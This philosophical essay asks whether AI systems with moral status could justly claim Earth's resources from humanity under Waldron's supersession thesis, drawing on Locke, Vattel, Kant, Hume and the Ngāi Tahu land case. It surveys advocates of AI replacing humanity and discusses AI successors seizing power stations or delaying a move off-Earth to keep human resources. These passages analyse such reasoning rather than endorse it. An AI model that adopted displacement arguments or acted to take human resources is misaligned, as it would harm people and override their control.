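# Cosmic Resource Abundance and the Scarcity Premise in Arguments for Displacing Humanity

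## How an argument about historic injustice could be turned against humanity

The supersession thesis is the claim in political philosophy that a change of circumstances can alter who is entitled to what. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed it to think about colonised land. On his account, settlers may have taken land unjustly in the nineteenth century, but their great-grandchildren may hold it justly today because so much has changed. By the same reasoning, an owner with valid title can lose the right to exclude other people if they come to depend on what he owns.

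The general form of that argument isn't limited to settlers, or to human beings. Suppose AI systems one day have moral claims of their own and need energy, materials and room to exist. If they needed what humans hold, would humans have to give it up? The universe is enormous, so the AI systems may well be able to get what they need elsewhere, but only if they can reach those resources in time. Someone could also argue for displacing humanity without appealing to need.

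An *entitlement* is a claim that other people have a duty to respect. A tenant who has paid the month's rent is entitled to the flat for that month, and the landlord may not give it to someone else, even if that person would enjoy it more.

A *need* is something a being requires to live at an acceptable level, as a diabetic requires insulin. Needing a thing is different from being able to benefit from it. A concert pianist might get far more out of a neighbour's piano than the neighbour does, and still not need it.

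*Scarcity* exists when the supply within reach cannot meet all the needs that depend on it. Five ventilators are enough for four patients but not for six, and another ventilator a day's drive away doesn't help a patient who needs it within an hour.

*Supersession* occurs when new circumstances change whether a holding is just. Suppose a hiker takes a companion's spare coat without asking. On a warm morning this is petty theft, and he should return it. By nightfall a river has carried off his pack, snow is falling, and he would freeze without the coat, while his companion is warm in another. He still owes at least an apology for wrongly taking the coat, but it is no longer wrong for him to wear it.

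Here, *incumbents* means living humans and their descendants, and *successors* means AI systems that have moral claims of their own and might take humanity's place.

### What Waldron argued

Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, says he had in mind the claims of Indigenous peoples in New Zealand, Australia and North America. He is a New Zealander descended from settlers, and he acknowledges that this background affects his views. On New Zealand's South Island, the British Crown acquired 34 million acres from the Maori tribe Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. Waldron does not dispute that such dealings were unjust, but he opposes *reversion*, the proposal that land and authority should go back to the original holders as though they had been entitled to them all along. New Zealand's population is now about twenty times what it was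 in 1840. Many people descend from both settlers and Maori, new technology has transformed what the land yields, and the millions of non-Maori New Zealanders have nowhere else they could reasonably go. He thinks it would be very odd if justice required the same distribution now as at first contact.

In its general form, the thesis is that an unjust act can leave some people without resources to which they are entitled (S1), but circumstances can then change so much that the later situation (S2) deprives nobody of anything to which they are entitled, judged by the needs, claims and deserts of the people alive at that point. The passage of time alone does not supersede the injustice; a drought can bring about in one year what took generations in New Zealand. Waldron also distinguishes whether a holding is still unjust from whether anyone owes compensation for the original wrong. Harrison (2021),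 in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, takes this distinction further, arguing that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to get the thing itself back, but that a claim that the wrongdoer make amends is much harder to defeat.

The supersession argument establishes less than it may seem to. Waldron warned in his original 1992 paper, which Christie quotes in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, that supersession does not always happen, and that whether it does depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, concludes that Waldron showed only that supersession is possible, and only in certain limited circumstances. In a later reply to his critics, Waldron added that supersession is a matter of degree.

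Christie, an Indigenous legal scholar in British Columbia, makes the more basic objection that theorists of supersession take their idea of justice, and therefore their list of the changes that count, from their own tradition, without considering Indigenous understandings of land and obligation. The same problem would arise with AI. Someone would have to decide what level of existence is acceptable for a machine, and if the AI successors were by then more powerful than humans, they might be the ones to decide.

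### The argument from need

The thesis can be turned on humanity without assuming that humans have done anything wrong, since they acquired what they hold before there were any AI systems to exclude. The relevant half of Waldron's idea is that rightful owners can lose the right to keep others out. In his illustration, several groups each have a waterhole until all but one of the holes nearby dry up, and the group with the remaining one may no longer exclude the others. Applied to AI, the argument would go as follows.

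1. The successors have moral status: what happens to them matters for their own sake.
2. They have needs, meaning things without which they cannot exist at an acceptable level.
3. Those needs cannot be met without resources that humans hold.
4. Need of that kind overrides an existing holding.
5. So humans must yield the resources.

Premise 3 is the *scarcity premise*, and most of what follows tests it. If the successors can meet their needs with resources from elsewhere, the conclusion does not follow, no matter how much moral status they have or how strong claims of need are in general.

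The first two premises are assumptions here. Whether a mind running on computer hardware could have moral status is a large, separate dispute. If it could, its needs would presumably include electricity and working hardware. But these can be used either to keep existing minds running or to make more of them, and only the first use looks much like the diabetic's insulin.

Waldron's support for premise 4 is conditional. In both his model and the New Zealand case, he identifies the key change as the presence of large numbers of people with "no practicable choice" but to live off the resources around them. He contrasts stranded colonists, who had lost their other options, with Israeli settlers in the Occupied Territories, who in his view could go home and were trying to expand theirs. Successors who could live perfectly well elsewhere and wanted the Earth too would not meet this condition.

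The word "practicable" also limits the reply that appeals to the size of the universe. Britain still exists, but Waldron thinks it absurd to tell millions of New Zealanders to move there, because it is on the other side of the globe and would not admit them. A distant galaxy might be equally useless to a digital mind whose power supply fails next week. So abundance matters only if the successors could use it when they need it.

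The successors, or people acting for them, might also abuse the thesis by seizing resources unjustly and then waiting for circumstances to make the seizure just. Once a billion digital minds depend on a set of power stations, returning the stations to their owners could kill them. Waldron accepts that facts created by an injustice can be among the circumstances that later supersede it. But he argues that people should stop an unjust act while it is under way, and reverse it at once if they fail to stop it. The chance that the result might some day become just is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone. If anything, he thinks, a foreseeable supersession strengthens the case for acting early, because the prospect adds to the victims' despair. This is a sound moral answer, but it is less reassuring about what would actually happen, since it helps humans only if they still have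 the power to intervene.

### Sharing, moving and dying out

"Humans must yield" could mean that humans must share what they have, that they must move elsewhere, or that others may let them die out. People easily confuse these claims, but the argument from need supports some of them much more strongly than others.

Waldron's reasoning supports only a duty to share. The owners of the last water must ration it so that everyone nearby can live, but they do not have to hand it over and leave. Borrowing from Kant, he describes the spirit of the thesis as the idea that people who are unavoidably side by side must divide the resources around them as if they were a new community. Sharing might still be painful. In Harrison's version of the thesis, which uses groups of stranded space explorers, the needy group may take so much that both groups drop from flourishing to bare subsistence. If humanity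 owed this much to its machines, it would survive but be much poorer.

Anyone arguing that humans must *move* would have to show that the two parties cannot live off the same resources in the same place, and that humans are the ones who should go. If there is plenty of room elsewhere, the successors do not need the Earth, and without that need humans' old entitlement stands. Someone might instead cite the room elsewhere as a reason for humans to go there and leave the Earth to the successors. But Waldron's question about practicable choices would also favour humans if, as seems plausible, machines can live in more places than creatures that need air.

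Need is weakest as a reason for letting humans die out, because humans also want to go on living. In Harrison's case, the taking is permissible partly because it does not threaten the survival of the people who lose by it. If only one group can survive, both groups are in need, and anyone who wants to give everything to the successors has to add that the successors' lives count for more, which is a claim about value that requires its own argument.

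Waldron calls ethnic cleansing a crime that people should block and punish, but he concedes that supersession can validate the results of a successful expulsion if the expelled people have no real prospect of returning. By that logic, an extinct humanity would have no claims left against whoever then held the Earth. His concession is about the aftermath, however, and the fact that nobody would be left to complain does not justify causing humanity's extinction.

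### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

Journalists and critics have recently begun to call people who think AI should replace humanity "AI successionists". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor", which the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Vox's reporter did not consider the view fringe. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people hold the belief, but that those who do are in very influential positions.

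Their reasons are mostly about how good the successors would be. Faggella told the symposium that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humans may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness further and feel bliss that humans cannot imagine, he argued, humans should let it do so. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarizes Faggella's position as a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. At a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, speaks of helping the universe's drive towards intelligence, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

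Other defences appeal to kinship or to destiny. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to the view, collects several. The roboticist Hans Moravec regards future machines as humanity's "mind children", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton also compares AI systems to children who grow into their own beings. In October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great outcome for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start up the next one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. Moravec, Sutton and Musk do not suggest that the machines would be short of anything.

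More cautious writers propose the same kind of test. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether AI successors would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and have art and curiosity. On the opposing side, *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the claim that humans ought to choose an AI successor because it could be "better".

The closest thing to a scarcity premise comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. He was referring to the rank of dominant species. Only one species can hold that rank, however many planets are available, but nobody needs it to live. Altman's remedy, in any case, was for humans to merge with AI.

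Merging belongs to a different family of views. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the label because it hides a larger group who also expect biological humanity to give way, but who want its successors to be transformed versions of existing people. Peter Thiel may be an example. In an interview that Torres (2025) discusses in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then described a wish to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. In this scenario, existing people become the new beings, so nobody takes over resources from anybody else and the supersession thesis does not apply.

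The need-based argument for displacing humanity is a reconstruction. No published work appears to apply Waldron's thesis to AI successors, and the advocates of succession are known for arguing from value, kinship or inevitability. But much of the evidence about them comes through journalists and opponents, who have picked the most striking lines, so the advocates' own writings may contain an appeal to need.

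Faggella's claim is closer to the pianist's than to the diabetic's, since it rests on how much good the successors would do with the resources. Giving them a second galaxy would not answer it, because they might do more good with the first one too, especially if they were what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans. The need-based argument can be answered by showing that there are enough resources for everyone. But it may also persuade more people, because someone who finds talk of a higher consciousness absurd can still believe that it is wrong to keep water from the thirsty.

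## Thought experiments: when another's need limits what you may keep

In Waldron's waterhole example, group G has a waterhole in the east of an imaginary plain, group F has another nearby, and group E has one further west. Waldron first used the example in 1992 and restated it in 2004 as three stories, which differ in how group F comes to depend on G's water.

### Three stories about one plain

In the drought story, the Gs may at first turn the Fs away, because the Fs have good water at home. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. The Gs acquired it fairly and have done nothing wrong since, but they must now share it and may have to ration their own drinking.

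In the intrusion story, the Fs wrong the Gs while water is still plentiful. Out of greed, they come to G's waterhole and force the Gs to share it, while keeping their own to themselves. They ought to leave. Then the same drought comes and F's waterhole dries up. The Fs are now entitled to a share of G's water, so justice requires the sharing that they had unjustly forced. Waldron thinks that anyone who lets circumstances affect whether a taking is fair must accept this result, since the only way to avoid it is to say that entitlements never respond to circumstances.

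In the stranding story, the intruders' own wrong helps to put them in need. The Fs leave home and settle beside G's waterhole. When the drought comes, they could have walked to E's waterhole from home, but the walk from G's is too long. Waldron grants for the sake of argument that the Fs deserve less because of what they did, then asks about their infant children, who have taken nothing from anyone and many of whom would die on the way. So the Gs must share, at least until the Fs can practicably go somewhere else.

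*The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people* (Truccone-Borgogno, 2022) uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of rights to explain why a drought can end a right. On that account, a person has a right when one of their interests is weighty enough to put other people under a duty. G's interest in having a waterhole to itself is weighty enough to require the Fs to stay away while they have water at home, but not to require them to die of thirst.

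Truccone-Borgogno calls this kind of loss supersession in a "weak" sense and gives three conditions for it: the holder loses the right without choosing to and without having done anything wrong, someone else gains a new right in its place, and a change of circumstances explains both. Weak supersession can happen where nobody has committed an injustice, whereas Waldron uses the word only where there was an earlier wrong. The weak sense is enough for the argument against humanity, which doesn't include a claim of earlier wrongdoing.

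### Changing one fact at a time

Waldron gives no quantities, but adding some helps show which facts matter. Suppose that G's waterhole yields 1,000 litres a day, that groups F and G have 100 people each, and that a person needs four litres a day to live. Each group needs 400 litres a day, so the waterhole can keep everyone alive with 200 litres to spare.

If F's own waterhole had not dried up, the Fs would have no claim to G's water, however much they preferred its taste. They would be taking something they merely wanted, as they were at the start of the intrusion story.

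If G's waterhole yielded only 400 litres, sharing it equally would give each person two litres, and everybody would die. Nothing in the stories implies that the Gs must die so that the Fs can live. Waldron's rationing scheme depends on there being enough water for both groups to survive.

If the Fs have a small spring of their own that yields 150 litres a day, they need only 250 litres from the Gs. In general, if newcomers need an amount *n* and can get an amount *r* from other sources in time, without depriving anyone else who needs it, their need-based claim on the owners is *n* − *r*, or zero if *r* is at least *n*. The total amount of water in the world affects this claim only through the part that the newcomers can reach.

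Waldron's plain has enough water throughout, since E's waterhole keeps working, but the Fs can't reach it from where they are. Harrison's stranded space explorers are in the same position. A third group's supplies are intact, but the needy group would die before reaching them.

E's waterhole also has an owner. If the Fs could reach it, the burden of rationing water would only shift from the Gs to the Es. An unclaimed lake would be a better answer. Resources beyond Earth look more like the lake, because as far as anyone knows nobody else depends on them.

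Suppose there is a lake with unlimited water that nobody owns, three days' walk from the Gs' waterhole, and that anyone who sets out with nothing to drink dies on the second day. The total supply of water is now infinite, but the Fs are as thirsty as before, so the lake's existence does not entitle the Gs to turn them away.

The Fs could reach it, though, if they carried enough water. Three days at four litres a day is 12 litres a person, or 12 kilograms. An adult can manage that, although somebody would have to carry the children's share. The whole group needs 1,200 litres for the journey. The Gs have 200 litres to spare each day after everyone has drunk, so they could save that much in six days and hand it over. After that, they would owe the Fs nothing more on grounds of need, except a share for anyone too frail to make the walk.

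Successors who could live well elsewhere but could not leave Earth without help might have a claim to the equivalent of the 12 litres, which would be enough energy, metal and launch capacity to establish themselves away from Earth. That could be a lot to provide, but it is far less than giving up the planet, and the obligation would end once they were established.

Whether an alternative is practicable is harder to judge when it depends on what people decide to do. Truccone-Borgogno faces this problem in his argument about the climate. He treats the greenhouse gases that the world can still safely emit as a shared waterhole, and argues that developing countries could lose their right to a full share if people in industrialized countries came to need part of it. One objection is that the industrialized countries could use clean energy instead. Truccone-Borgogno cites research finding it technically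 possible for 139 countries to meet 80% of their energy demand without fossil fuels by 2030, and all of it by 2050. He replies that technical possibility is not enough and that the change must also be politically feasible or likely.

By that standard, someone must actually be in a position to build what AI systems need in the asteroid belt. It isn't enough that physics would allow them to live there. But the standard can be too generous to the people making the claim. If the Fs have their 12 litres each and don't feel like walking, they are not in need. If their chief forbids the journey, the ordinary Fs are still in need, and the Gs may have to give them water while trying to change the chief's mind.

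### How much of the old right survives

When the Gs have to share, they don't necessarily lose their ownership permanently or completely. Truccone-Borgogno adopts two distinctions on this point from the philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore.

Supersession is *full* if the reasons behind the old right no longer have any weight, and *partial* if they have lost only some of it. In the numerical example, the Gs and the Fs each need 400 litres, and 200 are left over. If supersession is partial, the Gs may keep the extra 200, because the Fs don't need it. If it is full, the Gs' earlier ownership gives them no advantage, and each group might reasonably take 500 litres.

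The other distinction is about duration. *Dormant* supersession lasts only as long as the circumstances that caused it. When the rains return and F's waterhole fills up, the Gs regain the right to keep their own to themselves. Supersession is *final* if the right never revives. That could happen if the Fs stayed for generations and became so attached to the place that expelling them would be wrong, even if there was water elsewhere by then.

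A need-based claim against humanity would probably be dormant. It would be strongest early on, when successors exist but cannot yet use most of what lies beyond Earth. As they became able to use it, their need for human resources would shrink, and humans' right to exclude them would return. But if the early period lasted long enough for successors to build their lives around particular places on Earth, a temporary claim might become permanent. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how soon resources in space become usable, as well as how large they are.

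Julio Montero, a philosopher who works on Indigenous land claims in Argentina, doubts that need can transfer ownership. He argues that the thirsty Fs may be entitled to use G's water without coming to own it. They may also owe compensation for a past intrusion, and they may have to leave when they can meet their needs elsewhere. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, summarizes Montero as limiting supersession to people who lack the minimum that justice requires. On this view, the Fs are like a traveller who shelters in a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and may burn the firewood without acquiring a share in the cabin.

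Need is an even weaker basis for a claim to govern. In a footnote, Harrison draws on the philosopher Cara Nine to distinguish property in land from *territorial rights*, the right to make and enforce law there. Returning all the land to its original owners might leave the present occupants without a livelihood, but returning the authority to make laws is unlikely to threaten anyone's survival, so the occupants' needs are a poor reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, AI systems that needed electricity might be entitled to some of it, but their need would not entitle them to govern the country that generates it.

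In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply, Waldron concedes to his critics that supersession is a matter of degree, and he treats the waterholes as an example from one end of the range. But he rejects the suggestion that newcomers must always accept less than equal terms, either because they once took the resource wrongly or because somebody else had it first.

Montero's reading fits the original stories better. The Fs' thirst justifies giving them four litres each, but not a fifth litre or a vote on what happens to the waterhole. To justify those, Waldron has to rely on an idea he borrows from Kant, that unavoidable neighbours should share as a new community would. Someone could accept everything he says about the drought and still reject that idea. In the case of AI, the disagreement is about whether humans would be hosts with a duty to help or one of two parties with equal standing on Earth.

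### Arguments that do not depend on scarcity

Waldron thinks that changes other than need can also supersede an old entitlement. These changes do not require scarcity, so they could supersede it even if resources were abundant.

One is a change in people's attachments. Waldron quotes David Hume's observation that custom gives people an affection for whatever they have long enjoyed, while they "can easily live without possessions, which we never have enjoy'd". He cites the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who holds that most people own some things that feel almost like part of themselves. If such attachment helps to justify property, then a family that has farmed stolen land for generations acquires some claim to it, and the claim of the family that lost it may weaken because its members have had to build their lives around something else.

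Lambrecht writes that supersession seems to take a long time, since the occupants must have made the land central to their families' identity. That is true when their claim rests on attachment, but need can supersede a right much faster, within a week if people have no water.

The argument from attachment currently favours humans, because they have always lived on Earth and no AI system has a comparable history with it. It could count against them only after they had left or lost the planet. Abundance might then make their position worse, because descendants living comfortably elsewhere would be more likely to lose their attachment to Earth than descendants who were struggling. If humans accepted a generous offer to move, their descendants' claim to return might have weakened several generations later.

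Waldron has also argued that a change in what people expect of governments can supersede a claim to *sovereignty*, or ultimate political authority. A modern state runs hospitals, pensions and many other services that earlier governments never attempted, and he opposes returning power to a body that could not run them. Someone could make the same argument against returning power to humans if AI systems came to run an economy too complicated for any human government to manage. Practically free energy would not weaken that argument.

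This argument has a difficulty even in the colonial case. The gap in administrative capacity often existed when the colonisers arrived, and Waldron does not think it entitled them to take over. It's hard to see why a gap that could not justify seizing power should count so heavily against giving it back. The people who lost power may also have had no say in which tasks became part of governing, and if machines design a government for themselves, it could easily be one that only machines can run.

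A shift in the balance of power can change holdings too. Waldron takes this idea from Hume's account of how property begins. People first seize what they can and defend what they have. Eventually they see that they would all do better to stop fighting, so each agrees to let the others keep what they hold. If the balance of power later changes, the truce may collapse, and the next one may settle on a different division.

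Waldron admits that this falls slightly outside the supersession thesis, because in Hume's account nothing is just or unjust until there is a truce. He also denies that Hume's account gives the stronger side a right to win. Settlers who rely on force to establish their holdings cannot complain, on these grounds, if the people they displace use force to resist. If AI systems became much more powerful than humans, Hume's account might correctly predict who would end up with what, but it would not give humans a duty to hand anything over.

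### Hume on complete abundance

Hume also has an argument about plenty that seems at first to threaten human claims. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines that nature supplies everyone with everything they could want, without any work. He says nobody in such a world would bother to divide goods into mine and yours, because rules of property exist for their usefulness and would have no use there. His real examples are air and water, which people need more than anything else but don't claim as private property where they are plentiful.

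If the resources beyond Earth are so vast that the successors don't need what humans have, perhaps humans have no reason to insist on keeping it either.

But Hume imagines something much stronger than a large supply. In his world, a person who loses an apple can pick another just as good from the next branch. Someone who lost a house in Lisbon could not replace it with a piece of the asteroid belt. Even if building a new home in space became cheap, many people would not regard it as equivalent, for the reasons Hume gives when he writes about custom and affection.

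Hume's argument would also make it pointless for the successors to take anything, because if they could replace Earth's resources so easily that human ownership served no purpose, they could just as easily leave Earth alone. Hume is also talking about property. People would still have reason to object to being killed in a world where food was free, so abundance does not excuse a policy that removes humans along with their possessions.

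Hume thought the rules of property also give way under extreme scarcity. After a shipwreck or during a famine, he writes, people may take what they need to stay alive, regardless of who owned it. This is close to Waldron's drought. Human claims are safest between extreme scarcity and extreme abundance, where everyone can get enough to live on but has to work for it.

### Creating the scarcity that one pleads

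If need can override ownership, some people will have a reason to make themselves needy. Suppose there is no drought, but the Fs fill their own waterhole with sand and then ask for water from G's. This is a version of the *moral hazard* objection, which holds that the supersession thesis rewards people for creating the circumstances in which it applies.

Truccone-Borgogno's climate example shows how the problem can arise between generations. Two groups of countries, North and South, have 300 units of permissible emissions to last three generations. Each generation in each group needs 25 units to meet its basic needs, and its fair share is 50. The North's first generation uses 100. The South's first generation and both groups' second generations use 50 each, so only 50 units are left for the third. If the South's third generation took its full fair share of 50, the North's could not meet its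 basic needs. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that the South loses its right to 25 of those units, even though the North's first generation caused the shortage.

He defends this conclusion partly by pointing out that the North's first generation was only part of the cause, since other people's innocent emissions also contributed. That can't decide the matter, because if the North's ancestors alone had wasted the missing units, their grandchildren would still need 25 units and would still be innocent. Waldron's example of the infants supports the conclusion better, because a child's thirst has the same moral weight whether a drought or the child's father destroyed the waterhole. The same would apply to digital minds that somebody had created in large numbers in order to plead their needs.

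Waldron argues that once the Fs are stranded, justice requires the Gs to share their water. He therefore rejects announcing in advance that nobody will benefit from a shortage their own side caused. Refusing the Fs water to discourage future intruders would be like hanging an innocent man to deter criminals, because it would use one injustice to prevent another. He thinks people must do what justice requires and accept whatever incentives result.

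Others take incentives into account. A research project on historical injustice at the University of Graz, whose staff included Waligore and Truccone-Borgogno, began with the hypothesis that the best version of the thesis depends partly on how much it encourages people to change circumstances unjustly.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Waldron's comparison with the innocent man is a good reason not to let the Fs' children die, but it doesn't justify letting the adults profit. The Gs can provide water now and still demand that the Fs take only what they need, leave when they are able to, and pay for the damage later. If supersession limits the Gs' rights only in part and only while the need lasts, a group has little to gain by filling in its own waterhole.

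The duty of redress would also survive a long delay if Lambrecht is right that it rests on the victim's having been wronged. Many philosophers hold instead that a victim has a claim only if the wrong left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Descendants have trouble meeting that condition, because a large enough injustice changes who meets whom and which children are born. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp would not have existed without the expulsion, so it is hard to say that it made her worse off. But a person can be wronged without being made worse off. A man who secretly sleeps in a stranger's bed while she is away wrongs her, even if he does no damage and she never finds out. If being wronged is enough, a successor could not escape that duty by pointing out that the humans then alive owed their existence to what it had done.

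These measures do not remove the incentive to delay that dormant supersession creates. If the Gs' exclusive right revives as soon as the Fs have another source of water, any Fs who would rather stay have a reason not to look for one. Truccone-Borgogno notices the same problem with emissions, where a switch to clean energy would give developing countries a right to their full share, so people who would lose by that have a reason to delay the switch. AI systems that live on human resources, or the companies that own them, could have a similar reason to put off building in space, while humans would have a reason to speed up that construction, even at their own expense.

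## Historical cases: land taken on claims of crowding and of plenty

European writers defended the colonisation of America with two arguments that seem to contradict each other. Some argued that Europeans were short of land at home and needed more. Others argued that America had so much land that a settler could take some without making anyone worse off. Either way, settlers ended up on land that other people were living from, and the abundance of land did not protect those people.

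### Vattel on crowded Europeans

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argues in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758) that a nation may take part of a vast country whose people move from place to place and are too few to occupy all of it. He reasons that the earth belongs to humanity in general and exists to feed it, and that people had to settle and farm once they had multiplied beyond what wild food could support. He concludes that nations have a duty to cultivate the soil (section 81) and may not shut others out of more land than they need or can settle and cultivate. In his view, Europeans, "too closely pent up at home", could lawfully colonise land that its inhabitants neither particularly needed nor constantly used (section 209).

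Vattel's argument resembles Waldron's drought, in which one group is desperate and another has water to spare. But Vattel offers no evidence that the emigrants could not have lived at home, and feeling cramped is not like dying of thirst. He also speaks of confining the Indians within narrower limits, not of the two peoples sharing the land as equals.

He also measures how much land people need by how much they would use if they farmed. If everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, he says, the globe could not feed even a tenth of its inhabitants. By that standard, hunters have a surplus even if they rely on every acre they hold.

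If a digital mind could live on a tenth of the resources a person uses, Vattel's standard would make the other nine-tenths look like waste. But a hospital patient who needs three litres of oxygen a minute has none to spare, even if the patient in the next bed needs only one. A being's needs depend on the kind of life it leads, and Vattel gives no good reason why the newcomer's kind of life should be the standard.

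Vattel praised the English Puritans and William Penn for buying land from the Indians although they already had royal permission to settle. He called this moderation, so he evidently thought they could rightfully have taken the land without paying.

### Locke on leaving enough for others

Seventy years earlier, John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), had defended appropriation without mentioning crowded Europeans. He starts with a world that everyone holds in common. People own their labour, and by mixing it with something unowned, as when they gather acorns or plough a field, they make it their own, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who takes a long drink from a river wrongs nobody, because the others still have a whole river. Locke thinks the same is true of land where there is plenty of it (section 33). He concludes that a family could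 settle in one of the "vacant places of America" without giving the rest of mankind reason to complain (section 36).

In section 37 Locke adds that the settler benefits other people. He claims that an enclosed acre yields at least ten times as much as a wild one, so someone who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones has in effect given mankind ninety. This is true only if the farmer would otherwise have used the hundred. If a family hunts over a hundred acres and a stranger ploughs ten of them, the family is left with ninety. It gains only if the stranger trades his crop with it on terms that make up for its loss, and Locke's argument doesn't require him to.

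The bigger mistake is calling the land "vacant". Locke knew that people can hold land in common under rules. He writes that nobody in England may enclose part of a common without the other commoners' consent, because the law of the land protects it and what remained would not be as good (section 35). He did not extend this to American hunting grounds. Yet the Gitksan and Witsuwit'en, two peoples in what is now British Columbia, had precisely defined territories, rules about trespass and a kind of licensing for outsiders, as the Cree legal scholar Sanderson notes in *Against Supersession* (2011). Other Indigenous nations farmed, and the historian Francis Jennings, whom Sanderson quotes, judged that they grew maize as productively as the settlers who learned the methods from them.

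On Sanderson's reading, the Supreme Court of Canada still followed Locke's way of thinking in a 2005 case about Mi'kmaq land. Killing a deer could establish a right to hunt deer, but people could not establish title to land they had not tilled or enclosed.

Locke's argument from plenty can also protect people who already occupy land. In section 34 he writes that anyone who has equally good land left to improve should not meddle with what another person's labour has already improved. If humanity's successors had the asteroid belt to work on, this would be a reason for them to leave human cities and farms alone. Indigenous peoples got no such protection because Locke did not count their land as improved. A successor that reasoned as he did might likewise class a rainforest or an empty desert as waste.

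### Kant on settling without consent

Immanuel Kant rejected both defences of settlement. In section 62 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he allows people to visit foreign lands and offer to trade, but not to settle there as they please. Where the inhabitants are herders or hunters who depend on large open areas, newcomers may settle only by contract, and the contract may not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. Kant knew that colonisers claimed to bring benefits, but he replied, in a line Sanderson quotes, that good intentions "cannot wash away the stain of injustice" in the means used.

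Scholars disagree about Kant's general attitude to distant peoples. Flikschuh (2017) thinks in *Kant's Nomads* that calling him either an early imperialist or an early democrat oversimplifies him. But *Cosmopolitan Right, Indigenous Peoples, and the Risks of Cultural Interaction* also reads him as condemning European settlement while defending a limited right to visit.

In his essay on perpetual peace, excerpted in *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism (1795)*, Kant argues for allowing visits because people possess the earth's surface in common and cannot spread out over it for ever, so they must eventually put up with living near one another. Successors that could live away from the Earth would not have to remain neighbours, so the case for sharing the Earth on equal terms would be weaker for them.

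Kant allows hosts to turn strangers away unless the strangers would die as a result. According to *Common Possession of the Earth and Cosmopolitan Right*, he thinks a host who refused in that case would undermine his own claim to the territory, because the host's claim and the stranger's both rest on the original community of the earth. A shipwrecked sailor may therefore come ashore, but this does not entitle him to found a colony there.

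### When land became scarce in New Zealand

Waldron's main historical case is the Crown's purchase of most of New Zealand's South Island from Ngāi Tahu. By the Waitangi Tribunal's figures, quoted in Ngāi Tahu's *Claim History*, the Crown got nearly ten acres for each penny it paid and left the tribe about one acre for every thousand it had sold. New Zealand set up the Tribunal in 1975 to investigate Māori grievances against the Crown.

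The settlers were not short of land. The first people to run short were the original owners, Ngai Tahu, and the Crown's purchases caused their shortage. In the largest purchase, Kemp's Deed of 1848, the Crown obtained 20 million acres for £2,000. *Ngaitahu S.I. land grievance 138 years old*, a 1986 newspaper article, recounts that officials had orders to reserve "ample portions" for the Maori's present and future wants, which suggests that they thought there was enough for everyone. The deed guaranteed the tribe its villages and cultivated plots, but defined no reserves. In its newsletter *Te Manutukutuku* (1991), the Waitangi Tribunal described the tribe as left largely landless and impoverished. The Otago Daily Times (1991) reported the Tribunal's finding that Ngai Tahu had kept only enough land for bare subsistence, and so could not take up pastoral farming as the settlers did.

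The scarcity that matters to Waldron developed later, as the population grew, so it cannot justify the purchases. At most, it can justify the settlers' descendants staying.

Even for that purpose, the twentyfold increase in population is incomplete evidence, because new technology also made the land far more productive. If each acre yields ten times as much, to use Locke's figure as an illustration, feeding twenty times as many people takes only twice as much land. A larger population therefore does not need proportionally more land, and the same will be true of digital minds if hardware becomes more efficient as their numbers grow.

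The original owners protested as circumstances changed. The Waitangi Tribunal, in *The Ngai Tahu Report 1991*, dates their first protest to 1848, the year of Kemp's Deed. In 1887 a royal commissioner recommended a substantial endowment of land, but the government changed and nobody acted on his report. By 1991, according to Ngāi Tahu, at least a dozen commissions, courts and other inquiries had upheld the claim. Waldron's advice to reverse an injustice quickly did not help them. Although they complained at once and official bodies agreed with them, it took more than a century to reach settlement negotiations. Humans who lost control of resources to AI systems might likewise win every argument for getting them back and still not recover them.

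Patton doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions for supersession. He also thinks Waldron's argument has more limited consequences for Indigenous rights than people commonly suppose.

Sanderson objects that settler societies are still wronging living Indigenous people, so the injustice is not merely historic. Changed circumstances make the problem harder to solve, and solving it will probably require sacrifices, but they do not end the wrong. Waldron could reply that this assumes the wrong persists, which is the point at issue in the supersession thesis. That reply works only where the present occupants need what they hold. Much of the land in countries like New Zealand is undeveloped or owned by companies, and people would not go hungry if it changed hands.

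Where people do live on the land, they may need only some of the rights of ownership. An owner can normally use land, control what others do with it, and collect the income from it. The residents of a city built on wrongly taken land need to stay in their homes, but not necessarily to keep the income from the land, so the original owners could collect an affordable rent, with exemptions for anyone too poor to pay. By the same reasoning, successors who depended on a power station in Morocco might be entitled to its electricity, while its human owners might still be entitled to payment.

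### Telling people that there is room elsewhere

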